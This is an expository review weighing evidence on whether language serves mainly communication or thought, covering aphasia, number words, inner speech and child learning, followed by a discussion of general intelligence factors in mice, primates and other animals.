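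Fedorenko and colleagues argue that people use language mainly to communicate, sharing knowledge, thoughts and feelings. They cite the evidence from patients and brain scans. They also argue that languages are easy to produce, understand and learn, as one would expect of a code for sending messages.

Asoulin (2016) defends a qualified version of the opposite answer in *Language as an instrument of thought*. He accepts that animals think without language and that people do some of their thinking without it. He uses "language" to mean the mental machinery that puts phrases inside other phrases, as in "she said that he thought that it was late", rather than a particular language such as English or Japanese. He argues that this machinery not only expresses finished thoughts but also makes possible a kind of thought that only humans have. People can extend such thoughts without limit and rearrange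 their parts, so anyone who can think that Mary loves John can also think that John loves Mary.

He supports this with a thought experiment by the linguist Tanya Reinhart. In it, a genetic accident gives an ape all our concepts and our logic, but not our language faculty. The ape might have the concepts of rain, river and rising, but it could not combine them into the thought that the river rises when it rains. Logic works on whole statements, not single concepts, so the ape could do very little with it.

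The thought experiment makes it plausible that something has to combine concepts, but it doesn't show that language does this. Fodor proposed that a separate language of thought does. Asoulin thinks grammar is a better explanation. But Kean and colleagues tested two patients, S.A. and G.S., who had very little grammar left and could still combine ideas well enough to find rules.

Watumull (2024), in *Language Is a "Quite Useless" Tool*, replies that tests of such patients measure only what linguists call performance (how people use a language), not competence (what they know of it). Some people know a language perfectly well but cannot read it, and this doesn't mean that humans evolved a separate faculty for reading. Likewise, the patients' knowledge of language could still be structuring their thoughts even if they can no longer use it to speak or understand.

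That is possible, but S.A. could not reliably tell grammatical sentences from ungrammatical ones, so the surviving knowledge would have to be cut off from almost all use of language. Watumull also holds that no experiment could refute what we find by introspection about how we form thoughts, but if that is true, experiments can't support his view either.

Part of the disagreement is about the word "language". Watumull's version of the language faculty can combine musical notes and numbers as well as words, and he calls it "effectively" a language of thought. The "useless" in his title means that language, like art, isn't for anything, although people use it mainly to form thoughts. Evidence from patients and brain scans counts heavily against the claim that we reason in words and grammar, but it bears much less on whether some more abstract system builds both sentences and thoughts.

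### Do languages suit communication?

Common words such as "go" and "the" tend to be short, which saves speakers effort. Words that carry little information also tend to be short.

Words for relatives show a different kind of efficiency. English has one word, "grandmother", for a mother's mother and a father's mother, while Swedish has a word for each. A language with a separate word for every position in the family tree would be very precise but hard to learn, and one with a single word for all relatives would be easy to learn but not very useful. According to Fedorenko and colleagues, real languages balance simplicity and precision differently, but nearly all do so efficiently. Their kinship terms usually can't be made much simpler without losing information, or more informative without becoming more complicated. The same is true of words for colours and seasons.

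Word order is efficient too. In "Lana ate five apples", the words "five" and "apples" are linked in meaning, but "Lana" and "five" are not. Sentences are harder to produce and understand when linked words are far apart, because people have to remember the first word until they reach the second. Researchers measure this by adding up the distances, in words, between each pair of linked words in a sentence.

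Fedorenko and colleagues use the sentence "Alfred said that Zoe gave pizza to monkeys who wanted bananas". Its links have a total length of 13 in English order. Japanese puts verbs after their objects and the equivalent of "to" after its noun, so with English words the sentence would be something like "bananas wanted who monkeys to Zoe pizza gave that Alfred said". This looks chaotic to an English reader, but the total length of the links is still only 15.

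Very few languages put verbs after their objects but "to" before its noun. In such a language, the sentence would be "to bananas wanted who monkeys Zoe pizza gave that Alfred said", and the total would be 22.

| Linked words | English order | Rare order |
|---|---|---|
| Alfred – said | 1 | 1 |
| said – that | 1 | 2 |
| that – gave | 2 | 1 |
| Zoe – gave | 1 | 2 |
| gave – pizza | 1 | 1 |
| gave – to | 2 | 7 |
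| to – monkeys | 1 | 4 |
| monkeys – wanted | 2 | 2 |
| who – wanted | 1 | 1 |
| wanted – bananas | 1 | 1 |
| **Total** | **13** | **22** |

Nearly all the extra length comes from "to", which is now at the start of the sentence, far from both "monkeys" and "gave". The opposite mixture, with English verb order but "to" after its noun, is also rare and has a total length of 20. English and Japanese both avoid the extra length because their word order is consistent. Analyses of 37 languages found that the links in real sentences were shorter than in random reorderings of the same words.

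Short links would also help someone composing sentences silently, so they don't prove that language is for communication. Fedorenko and colleagues accept that some of these features could have other explanations.

Protection against noise is harder to explain if language is an aid to private thought. Suppose a listener misses one of the two nouns in a sentence about a girl kicking a boy. If she hears "the girl kicked", she can tell from English word order that the girl did the kicking. In a language that puts both nouns before the verb, "the girl kicked" could also mean that someone kicked the girl. Gibson and his colleagues have suggested that this is why some languages changed from subject–object–verb order to the English order. Nobody mishears their own thoughts, so a thinker would gain nothing from the change. But noise can't be the whole explanation for word order, since about 47 per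 cent of languages still put the verb last, compared with 41 per cent that use the English order. Many verb-last languages mark who did what in other ways, such as word endings.

Asoulin thinks grammar is badly designed for communication. In "Instinctively, eagles that fly swim", the word "instinctively" goes with "swim", although "fly" is closer. Listeners could more easily apply a rule that linked it to the nearest verb, but children learning a language don't seem to consider such a rule. They follow the sentence's structure instead. Asoulin concludes that grammar suits the mind's internal computations, and that word order matters only when we turn the result into speech or signs.

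This is a good argument against the idea that grammar makes everything as easy as possible for the listener. But people also need to communicate complicated messages. Under a nearest-verb rule, a speaker could not use an opening "instinctively" to describe how these eagles swim. Fedorenko and colleagues think grammar has layers of structure because it must be simple enough to learn and able to express a great many meanings.

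Asoulin also points out that children learn language in the same way whether they hear it, see it signed or feel it through touch. He takes this to mean that sending messages is a secondary use of language. But a communication system that worked through several channels would have the same property, so this doesn't favour either side.

### Is ambiguity a flaw?

Chomsky has long argued that if language were for communication, it would not contain so much ambiguity. For example, "John said Bill left yesterday" could mean that Bill left yesterday or that John said so yesterday. Asoulin also points to "garden path" sentences, which lead readers into a wrong interpretation, such as "The horse raced past the barn fell", which means that the horse that someone raced past the barn fell over. He argues that such sentences are side effects of a system that builds structures efficiently, and that they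 cause trouble only when people use the system to communicate.

Fedorenko and colleagues reply that ambiguity makes communication more efficient. Someone who says she is going to the bank to pay in a cheque doesn't need a special word to rule out the river bank. Suppose a language has room for 1,000 very short words and its speakers often need to express 3,000 meanings. If each word can have only one meaning, 2,000 meanings will need longer words. If each word can have three, the short words will cover them all, provided context usually makes clear which meaning the speaker intends. Fedorenko and colleagues mention an artificial language, designed to be free of ambiguity, that was so complicated that people could not learn it.

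They also argue that ambiguity counts against the thought account, because our thoughts don't seem ambiguous. A person who thinks that Bill left yesterday doesn't wonder whether she means that John spoke yesterday.

Their explanation works well for words with several meanings. It is less convincing for garden path sentences, which don't seem to help anyone, although an efficient system could still produce a few bad results. The argument about unambiguous thoughts counts only against the view that we think in a spoken language such as English. In Asoulin's account, the internal structures are unambiguous too, and ambiguity appears when people turn them into a string of words. So ambiguity is compatible with both accounts, and it no longer counts against the communication account as Chomsky thought it did.

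### Does a good fit show what language evolved for?

A trait may be useful for something other than what it first evolved for. Feathers probably kept dinosaurs warm before any of them could fly. Biologists call this exaptation, and Fedorenko and colleagues mention it as a reason not to make strong claims about how language began. They argue only that communication is the main function of language in modern humans.

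This caution is sensible, because languages can change much faster than brains evolve. English speakers shortened "television" to "TV" within a few decades. Common words will become short if people talk to each other for long enough, whatever the capacity for language originally did. Short words and short links are therefore good evidence of how people use languages, but not of why our ancestors first acquired one.

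Asoulin's argument has the same limitation. Even if grammar suits internal computation better than communication, this doesn't show that it spread because it helped people think. He accepts that the reason a trait survived can differ from the reason it has its present structure. He also thinks that a trait's biological function depends on what we are trying to explain. The heart is a pump if we want to explain circulation, but a doctor listening for disease is interested in the noise it makes. If he is right, language could be for communication in a theory of evolution and for thought in a theory of grammar, and it would have no single true function.

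### What could language add to thought?

Even if language is mainly for communication, it could still help people think. It might do so in four ways, and each implies something different about people without language.

| Role of language | How it would help | What we should find without it |
|---|---|---|
| Medium of thought | Some thoughts consist of words and grammar | People cannot have those thoughts |
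| Aid to memory | Words keep information in mind | Tasks with a lot to remember become harder |
| Help in learning | Words draw attention to useful ideas | People learn some ideas late or never |
| Carrier of culture | People pass on what they have discovered | Each generation has to rediscover most things |

Darwin thought that people need language for long trains of thought. *Language and Thought* (2025), which discusses Darwin's *The Descent of Man*, defends the more moderate view that language makes some kinds of inference much easier. That view is compatible with patients who reason without language, as long as the inferences that language makes easier are still possible without it.

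### Does language join separate systems together?

Carruthers and the psychologist Elizabeth Spelke proposed that language could be a medium of thought in a limited way. If the mind contains many specialised modules, something has to combine their outputs. They suggested that sentences do this, because a phrase such as "left of the blue wall" can combine a direction with a colour.

The best-known evidence came from experiments by Linda Hermer and Spelke in the 1990s. A child watched someone hide a toy in a corner of a small rectangular room, then turned round with her eyes covered until she lost her bearings. If all the walls are white, nobody can do better than choose between two corners, because a corner with a long wall on its left and a short wall on its right looks just like the one diagonally opposite. When one short wall was blue, adults used it to find the right corner, but young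 children still searched the two matching corners about equally often. The children seemed able to use the shape of the room but not to combine it with the colour of the wall.

In 1999 Spelke's group found that adults who did the task while repeating recorded speech made the same mistakes as young children. Adults who repeated a rhythm instead could still use the blue wall. This looked like strong support for the proposal, because blocking language seemed to stop adults from combining information as they normally do.

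Later experiments weakened this proposal considerably. Amy Learmonth, Nora Newcombe and their colleagues found that young children could use a coloured wall when the room was larger. Kristin Ratliff and Newcombe (2008) reported that adults who were repeating speech could also use the wall if the room was larger or the researchers explained the task clearly. They also found that a spatial distraction interfered at least as much as a verbal one. It is hard to see why a child should need language to combine colour and shape in a small room but not in a large one. As further evidence against the proposal, Fedorenko and colleagues cite people with severe aphasia who can still find their way around.

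Language may still help people combine information, even if it isn't the only way to do so. Casto, Ivanova and colleagues (2025), in *What Does It Mean to Understand Language?*, argue that understanding a sentence involves building a detailed mental model of the situation it describes. Someone who hears that the keys are under the blue cushion to the left of the door has to combine a colour, an object and a direction. She learns from the sentence which ones to combine, but the resulting model need not consist of words.

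### Do people need number words to think about exact numbers?

Exact numbers are better evidence that language matters. The Pirahã, a hunter-gatherer people in the Amazon, appear to have no words for them. In 2008 Michael Frank, Daniel Everett, Evelina Fedorenko and Edward Gibson asked Pirahã speakers to describe a group of objects as its size changed. Earlier researchers had translated a Pirahã word as "one", but when the group was shrinking, speakers used it for as many as six objects. The word seems to mean something closer to "few".

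The researchers then asked people to put out the same number of objects as they had seen. When the first set stayed in view and was easy to pair off with the second, people usually matched it exactly. When the researchers hid the set, or dropped the objects into a can one at a time, people's answers were only roughly right, with larger errors for larger numbers. The researchers concluded that number words are a tool for keeping track of exact amounts. Caleb Everett and Keren Madora later found that some Pirahã made errors even when the objects stayed in view, so the Pirahã may have more difficulty with exact numbers than the first study suggested.

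English speakers do something similar when they can't use words. In 2012 Frank, Fedorenko, Gibson and two colleagues gave them the same kinds of task while distracting them with a verbal one, and they too estimated. Only verbal distractions had this effect, even though the researchers adjusted the difficulty of the distractions for each person, which answers the objection that verbal ones may simply be harder.

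The Pirahã also differ from Americans in many ways besides language, including schooling and the use of money. Benjamin Pitt, Gibson and Steven Piantadosi (2022) reduced this problem by comparing people within one society, the Tsimane of Bolivia, where some adults can count much further than others. They gave 30 adults a simple matching task and estimated when each person switched from exact numbers to approximate ones. No one's switch came after the highest number they could count to. The researchers concluded that language makes exact concepts of larger numbers possible.

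Two years after drawing this conclusion, Gibson and Piantadosi wrote with Fedorenko that no tested form of thought requires language. Both claims can be true if people need number words to learn exact numbers but not to use them later. This would fit the men with aphasia who could still do arithmetic, two of whom had trouble with number words. Fedorenko and colleagues also point out that a symbol for an exact amount can be a numeral such as "9" rather than a word.

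*Talking to Ourselves* takes the Pirahã study as evidence for a stronger view, that we think about whole numbers by using number words in our heads. People often do count that way, but the results from the men with aphasia suggest that they don't have to. The Tsimane study also can't fully separate language from practice, since adults who can count further may have spent more time at school or buying and selling.

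Living among people who use numbers is not enough to teach someone to represent exact amounts. Lupyan and his colleagues cite a 2011 study of deaf adults in Nicaragua who had never learned a conventional language and had difficulty with exact amounts, even though numbers were used all around them. They might have done better if someone had taught them a reliable way to count with fingers, tally marks or beads. The evidence suggests that people need some system of symbols to learn larger exact numbers, and most of us use number words.

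### Does everyone have an inner voice?

Many people experience some of their thinking as inner speech, a silent voice in the head, which can aid memory. In *Inner speech in motor cortex and implications for speech neuroprostheses*, two people with brain implants counted silently. Nobody told them to use words, but the number words that a computer decoded from their brain activity tended to get higher as they counted.

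Inner speech can also remind people what they are supposed to be doing. *Language as a revisable control representation in human and artificial systems* describes experiments in which people switched between tasks while repeating a word or sound to block inner speech. This slowed their switching when the cue for the next task was a single letter, but not when it was a full word. If the word "add" is already on the screen, people have less need to remind themselves what to do.

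But not everyone reports an inner voice. Nedergaard and Lupyan (2024) used a questionnaire to find 47 adults who reported a lot of inner speech and 46 who reported little, then gave them four tasks. In the first, they had to remember five words in order. In the second, they judged whether the names of two pictured objects rhymed. In the third, they alternated between adding 3 and subtracting 3, sometimes with nothing to remind them which came next.

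| Average result | More inner speech | Less inner speech |
|---|---|---|
| Unrelated words remembered in the right place, out of 5 | 4.19 | 3.69 |
| Correct on rhymes with similar spelling, such as "sock" and "clock" | 92% | 84% |
| Correct on other rhymes, such as "drawer" and "door" | 84% | 78% |
| Correct when alternating sums without a reminder | 95% | 93% |

People with less inner speech did worse at remembering words and judging rhymes, but the small difference in alternating sums could easily be due to chance. The fourth task tested whether words affect how we see things. People are slower to say that two pictures are different if both show cats than if one shows a cat and the other a dog. This effect was equally strong in both groups, so it may not depend on silently naming the animals.

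Among people who said they had talked aloud during the word and rhyme tasks, the two groups did about equally well. This suggests that speech helps with these tasks whether it is silent or spoken aloud. But people chose whether to talk aloud, and the groups were too small to test this precisely. The tasks that showed a difference were also about the sounds of words, so the results provide little evidence about reasoning in general.

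Nedergaard and Lupyan proposed the name "anendophasia" for a lack of inner speech. Lind (2025), in *Are There Really People With No Inner Voice?*, objects that they have no compelling evidence that anyone lacks it completely. The objection is fair, because they drew their low inner speech group from the lowest fifth of scores on the questionnaire, and people with low scores may still have some inner speech. Another commentary, *Fidelity Versus Validity Using Anendophasia as an Example*, suggests that people with little or no inner speech do exist and are probably common. But it argues that researchers need to examine people's experiences directly, and that differences in test scores can't establish what those experiences are like.

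Self-reports and tests can give different impressions of inner speech in people with aphasia. In a small pilot study, *Inner speech in the daily lives of people with aphasia*, most participants said they used inner speech often. But *Inner speech deficits in people with aphasia* found that people with aphasia had great difficulty judging silently whether words rhyme. They may have an inner voice that isn't accurate enough for rhyming, or the task may be a poor test of it.

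Watumull is right that someone who hears no inner voice could still be thinking with language unconsciously. But hearing an inner voice doesn't show that a person is using it to think. They might be repeating thoughts they have already had, or keeping them in memory for the next step.

Language may support reasoning in other ways than by holding words in memory. Baldo and colleagues studied people with a form of aphasia that leaves them able to repeat what they hear but badly impairs their understanding of it. They did very badly at reasoning. If language helped only by letting people repeat words to themselves, they should have done better, though their injuries may also have damaged brain areas used for reasoning.

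The effect of language also depends on the task. In *Situating language in higher-order cognition*, Gennari (2025) argues that people use language in a non-verbal task when it suits their goals and the task's demands. This could explain why an inner voice helps with some problems but not others, but the theory needs to predict which problems these will be.

### Do words help children learn ideas?

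Young children often talk aloud to themselves while they work on something difficult. *Private speech* describes two explanations for this. The psychologist Jean Piaget thought children do it because they cannot yet take another person's point of view. Lev Vygotsky thought they are learning to guide themselves with words that adults first used to guide them. On his account, inner speech develops from conversation. For example, a child who has heard "try the corner pieces first" later says it aloud to herself, and eventually thinks it silently.

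Words can also help children notice relations between things. Suppose an adult has a small pot and a medium one, and a child has a medium pot and a large one. The adult hides a sticker under the bigger of her pots, and the child has to look under the bigger of his. Young children are tempted to choose their medium pot because it looks like the one the adult used. In tasks of this kind, calling the bigger object "daddy" and the smaller one "baby" can help them choose correctly. Lupyan and his colleagues add that people learn categories more easily when the categories have names, even if their experience is otherwise the same.

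Fedorenko and colleagues are sceptical about how much this shows. They cite evidence that the language network is already separate from the reasoning networks in young children, and that some deaf people learn to reason about relations despite having had little language. The evidence from deaf people does count against the claim that children need words to learn about relations. The evidence from young children's brains is weaker, because a word could teach a child to notice relative size even if she later used other parts of her brain to reason about it.

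The experiments with labels are good evidence that words can help people learn some things, but they don't show that only words can do this. An adult who pointed to the bigger pot and spread her arms wide might do as well as one who called it "daddy".

### How does language carry culture?

The two sides agree most about culture. Fedorenko and colleagues think that our species probably could not have succeeded as it has without passing knowledge from one generation to the next, and that language made this possible on a large scale. Lupyan and colleagues go further and think that vocabulary itself contains discoveries. Very few people could invent a system of number words, but almost any child can learn one. The same is true of thousands of other useful ideas that earlier speakers named.

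This role has the widest support, although some of the evidence is indirect because nobody can compare human history with a version in which people could not talk. People also learn by watching and copying each other, but copying works much better for learning to tie a knot than for learning what happened last winter or why a plant is poisonous.

Even if language is mainly for communication, it can still greatly affect what people can think about. S.O., the professor with aphasia, could still do some mathematics after he lost most of his grammar, but he would have struggled to learn it if nobody had been able to explain it to him.

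## Do other animals have general intelligence, specialised abilities or both?

Mice have no language or schooling, so if some mice do well on many kinds of task and others do badly on all of them, neither can be the reason. Laboratory mice also grow up in almost identical conditions, so their upbringing can explain little of the difference. A general factor in mice would show that such a factor can arise without language or schooling, though both could still contribute to the human one.

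Burkart and colleagues reviewed the evidence in 2017, and the journal published 28 commentaries with their review, many of them critical.

### Do mice have a general factor?

Much of the evidence comes from Louis Matzel and his colleagues, whose standard battery has five learning tasks. Mice learn to fear a signal that comes before a shock, to act in time to avoid something unpleasant, to run a maze, to find food by smell, and to swim to a hidden platform. In 2003 they tested 56 mice and found a general factor that accounted for 38 per cent of the variance in their scores. In 2008 they found the same percentage in 241 mice.

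Burkart and colleagues point out that this is about the same share as in people, but the comparison overstates the similarity. The mouse studies used principal components analysis, which inflates this share when there are only a few tasks. With five tasks, 38 per cent implies an average correlation of only about 0.22. Five human tests that correlated at 0.45 would give 56 per cent.

Small samples also raise the figure, because some correlations come out high by chance. In a sample of 56 mice, even five unrelated tasks would give a first component explaining about 28 per cent of the variance. With 241 mice, this falls to about 24 per cent. The larger study is therefore much better evidence that mice have a general factor, though a weaker one than people have.

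Mice with higher *g* were also better at ignoring distractions. In a mouse version of the Stroop task, sights and smells gave conflicting cues, and the mice had to follow one and ignore the other. Performance on this task was more closely related to *g* than memory capacity was, and much more closely than how long a mouse could remember. In another experiment, with 29 mice, training working memory raised *g*, mainly by improving attention. This is surprising because people who train their working memory mostly improve only on similar tasks. Researchers would need to repeat such a small experiment before concluding that training works better in mice than in people.

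### Are some mice simply bolder or quicker to learn?

An animal can fail a test for reasons that have nothing to do with intelligence. Two of the commentators, Ludwig Huber and Charles Locurto, stress that animals also differ in their senses, movements and motivation. A timid mouse, for example, might do badly on every test because it cowers in a corner.

Matzel's team had looked for such effects in 43 mice, using 21 measures of traits such as exploration, fear, stress, strength and balance. General activity, physical ability and direct measures of fear did not explain *g*, but mice with higher *g* did explore more. But exploration doesn't seem to be the cause of higher *g*. Anti-anxiety drugs and early exposure to unfamiliar places both made mice explore more, and neither improved their learning.

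Differences in motivation and attention can also affect primates' test results, but researchers have rarely checked for this. Female marmosets and tamarins have solved problems better than males, but females of these small monkeys are also keener on food, and males spend more time watching for danger. When researchers took into account whether marmosets were looking at the test, the males did as well as the females.

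Another objection, from Jayden van Horik and Stephen Lea, is that the tasks may be too alike. An animal that learns quickly that food is under the blue lid may also learn quickly that food is in the left-hand corner. Both tasks reward fast learning of associations, so a factor common to such tasks might measure only the speed of that learning. Van Horik and Lea suggest first training every animal to the same standard, then giving each one a new problem that it can solve only by applying what it has learned.

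Burkart and colleagues welcome the suggestion, and one mouse study had already done something similar. Matzel's team taught 26 mice what some items meant, then tested whether they could infer the meaning of a new one by elimination. Mice with higher *g* did better, and they also searched a complicated maze more efficiently. This makes it less likely that *g* is only how fast mice form associations, though 26 mice are too few to settle the question.

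### Why do primate studies disagree?

The table compares the largest mouse study with studies of other animals.

| Animals | Tasks | Result |
|---|---|---|
| 241 mice | 5 | General factor, 38% of the variance |
| 30 rhesus macaques | 6 | General factor, 48% |
| 22 cotton-top tamarins | 11 | General factor and no group factors |
| 106 chimpanzees | 15 | Two factors, neither of them general |
| 99 chimpanzees | 13 | General factor, with loadings from 0.05 to 0.61 |
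| 68 border collies | 6 | General factor, 17% |
| 16 New Zealand robins | 6 | General factor, 34% |

Several of these results are weaker than they look. The macaques ranged from young adults to very old animals, and the general factor declined with age. If old monkeys do worse at everything, the tasks will correlate even if they have nothing else in common. With six unrelated tasks and only 16 robins, the first component would explain roughly a third of the variance by chance, so the robins' 34 per cent is not by itself evidence of a general factor.

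The two chimpanzee studies are harder to reconcile, because they used versions of the same battery of tests. Esther Herrmann and her colleagues, who designed it, found one factor for spatial tasks and another for a mixture of physical and social ones. William Hopkins and his colleagues found a general factor, and estimated that genetic differences accounted for 53 per cent of the variation in it. They got similar results when they retested 86 of the chimpanzees two years later.

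Part of the disagreement comes from the statistical methods. Herrmann's team grouped the tasks by type before the analysis, while Hopkins's team derived the factors from the data. When Hopkins's team rotated the axes towards clusters of similar tasks, as Thurstone had done with human tests, their general factor seemed to disappear too.

The battery may also be poor at detecting a general factor. Herrmann's team gave it to 105 two-year-old children and found three factors but no general one, although Gignac's analysis of standard intelligence tests had found one in children of two and a half. Scores on some of the tasks also varied too little to correlate strongly with anything. The absence of a general factor in the first chimpanzee study is therefore weak evidence that chimpanzees lack one.

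### Are some species more intelligent in general?

Researchers can also compare the average performance of different species. If species that are good at one kind of task tend to be good at others, there is a general factor across species, which Burkart and colleagues call *G* to distinguish it from *g* within a species.

*G* does not imply *g*, because a pattern across groups can differ from the pattern within them. Larger species of mammal generally live longer than smaller ones, but large breeds of dog die younger than small breeds. Similarly, a difference in brain size might make one species better than another at everything, while members of the same species differ too little in brain size for it to matter. *g* could also arise from something that has no effect on *G*, such as harmful mutations that only some individuals carry.

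The evidence for *G* in primates is fairly strong. Robert Deaner and his colleagues combined results from nine kinds of laboratory experiment on 24 species or groups of species, and a general factor correctly predicted 85 per cent of the rankings. Reversal learning, in which an animal learns that food is under one object and must switch when the experimenter moves it to another, was the best single guide to this factor. Simon Reader and his colleagues instead counted published reports of tool use, innovation, social learning, deception and extracting hidden food. Across 62 species, one factor accounted for 65 per cent of the variance. Both versions of *G* correlated with brain size and with each other.

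Shuker, Barrett and colleagues object to the counts in *General intelligence does not help us understand cognitive evolution* (2017). An observer watching a larger group will see more of every behaviour, so all the counts will rise together. Leaf-eating primates also tend to live in small groups and have little use for tools, so a species' way of life could make behaviours occur together even if they depend on separate mental systems.

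Burkart and colleagues reply that if the counts were only noise, they would not correlate with brain size or self-control. But the objection is that the counts are biased, and bias can produce such correlations. Primates with bigger brains tend to have more complex social lives, so group size could affect both the counts and their correlation with brain size. Deaner's results answer the objection better, because the number of animals in a wild group cannot inflate scores in a laboratory experiment.

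Studies that test individuals from several species have been less successful at finding a general factor. Federica Amici and her colleagues analysed 17 tasks taken by 99 animals from seven primate species and found none. Burkart and colleagues suggest that individual scores are noisier than species averages and that some of these species are too similar in *G* for a difference to show.

In another commentary, Michael Woodley of Menie and colleagues offered further support for *G*, reporting that human children beat chimpanzees by the widest margins on the tasks with the highest *g* loadings. The correlation approached 1 when they kept only the three tasks on which children's scores varied most. Burkart and colleagues consider this a solution to the puzzle, but with only three tasks, a correlation above 0.95 would occur by chance about one time in ten.

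### Can a learned skill look like an instinct?

Animals also have specialised abilities. A digger wasp measures a hole before leaving a larva and its prey inside, and if something interrupts the wasp, it has to restart the whole sequence. Burkart and colleagues call such an evolved system a primary module. It does one job and develops reliably in every normal member of the species, although it may need practice or ordinary experience. A kitten's pouncing on small moving objects is another example.

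A secondary module is a skill that an individual has learned so well that it has become automatic. Chimpanzees from communities that use tools see a stick as a possible tool without working it out, while genetically similar chimpanzees from other communities do not. People who have practised algebra know what to do with an equation just as effortlessly. In this account, individuals use general intelligence to learn a skill, but need little of it once the skill is automatic.

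Fodor counted speed and automatic operation among the marks of a module, but they therefore cannot show that a system evolved for its present job. Researchers also need to know how the skill develops and which animals have it. Moving young animals between groups is especially informative. Young macaques raised in a different social setting change how readily they make peace after a fight, a tendency biologists usually consider typical of the species.

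Secondary modules could also hide a general factor. Suppose one chimpanzee has spent years fishing for termites and another outwitting rivals. Each will do best on the tests closest to its experience, so scores on different tests may not correlate even if general intelligence built both skills. This is plausible, but it could be used to explain away any negative result. To avoid that, Burkart and colleagues recommend testing animals with similar upbringings and leaving out tasks, such as tool use, that some may have practised.

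Ivo Jacobs and Peter Gärdenfors object that real abilities do not fall neatly into two kinds. A duckling's tendency to follow is a textbook instinct, but soon after hatching the duckling has to learn what to follow. This is normally its mother, but it can even learn an abstract relation such as "same" or "different". Burkart and colleagues answer that primary modules can involve learning and that animals have a mixture of both kinds. That is reasonable, but it makes the boundary between the kinds depend on how much of a skill experience determines, which is a matter of degree.

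### Could an entirely modular animal have a general factor?

Franck Ramus argues that mental systems that evolved for separate purposes still depend on many of the same genes, so a gene that affects one ability will often affect others. He thinks this could produce *G* as well as *g*, because some of the genes that change as two species separate will affect several abilities.

Rosalind Arden and Brendan Zietsch apply the argument about harmful mutations to animals and therefore expect to find *g* in most species, whether or not those species have general intelligence.

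Burkart and colleagues reply that if *g* reflects general intelligence, abilities that come from primary modules should correlate less strongly than learned ones. If *g* reflects only general health or the quality of the nervous system, the abilities from primary modules should correlate as strongly as any others. This is a good test in principle, but researchers would first have to agree on which abilities come from primary modules.

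Another test would use inbred mice, which are nearly identical genetically. If mutations are the main cause of *g*, then *g* should almost disappear in these mice. One of Matzel's studies found a general factor that accounted for 31 per cent of the variance in 56 mice of an inbred strain. But the sample included both young and old mice, and the old ones had lower *g*, so age could have produced the correlations.

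Burkart and colleagues also accept that *g* may emerge from several processes that overlap or strengthen each other, as in process overlap theory and mutualism. They argue that natural selection could still favour animals in which these processes work well together. This makes their claim easier to defend but weaker. Even a convincing general factor in mice would not settle whether mice have anything like psychological *g*.

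### Why would general intelligence evolve?

Large brains use a lot of energy and take a long time to grow. General intelligence is also risky, because an animal that experiments by itself may discover nothing useful or poison itself. If it does make a discovery, its offspring inherit the ability to experiment but not the discovery.

According to the cultural intelligence hypothesis, learning from others makes a large brain worthwhile. A young orangutan learns which fruits are safe and how to open them by watching its mother, so it gains more useful skills from a given amount of brain. Species with many chances to learn socially should therefore evolve large brains and general intelligence more easily. In both birds and primates, species that innovate more also tend to do more social learning and have bigger brains.

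Andrew Whiten, who helped to develop the hypothesis, objects that learning from others can also replace intelligence. Wild chimpanzees crack nuts with tools only in the far west of Africa, although suitable nuts and tools exist elsewhere. Chimpanzees from East Africa can learn the skill by watching, so once one animal has invented it, the others don't need to be clever enough to invent it themselves. Burkart and colleagues agree with Whiten that their hypothesis explains how animals can sustain general intelligence, rather than what it is useful for. They also point out that a learner still has to practise, though practising a known technique is very different from solving a new problem.

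Octopuses are another difficulty because they use tools and solve problems, although most live alone, die young and have no contact with their parents. Kay Holekamp and Risto Miikkulainen prefer the view that general intelligence evolves because it helps animals cope with unpredictable surroundings. Burkart and colleagues reply that this would help many species, so it doesn't explain why only some evolved large brains. They treat octopuses as a possible exception, but also suggest that octopus abilities may turn out to be specialised. At the time, nobody had given octopuses a broad enough set of tests to find out.

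### What do toddlers do better than apes?

Michael Tomasello, Herrmann and their colleagues used the name "cultural intelligence hypothesis" for the narrower proposal that humans have evolved special social skills that let children learn from others at an early age. In 2007 they gave 16 tasks to 105 two-year-old children, 106 chimpanzees and 32 orangutans. The physical tasks tested understanding of space, quantities and causes. The social tasks tested learning by watching, communication, and understanding what someone is looking at or trying to do.

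The children did about as well as the chimpanzees on the physical tasks and better than both ape species on the social ones. If the children had simply been more intelligent in general, they should have done better on the physical tasks too. The results favour specialised social skills, at least at age two. But the experimenters were human, which probably made the social tasks easier for children than for apes.

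Other primates also show that social and physical abilities can evolve separately. Marmosets and tamarins do better than capuchin and squirrel monkeys on social tasks but worse on physical ones. This resembles a double dissociation, but between species rather than patients.

The children's result does not rule out a later difference in general ability. Human adults are also far better than chimpanzees at physical problems, so much of that advantage must develop after the age of two. Learning from other people is an obvious possible cause. If so, specialised social skills would help to build general ones.
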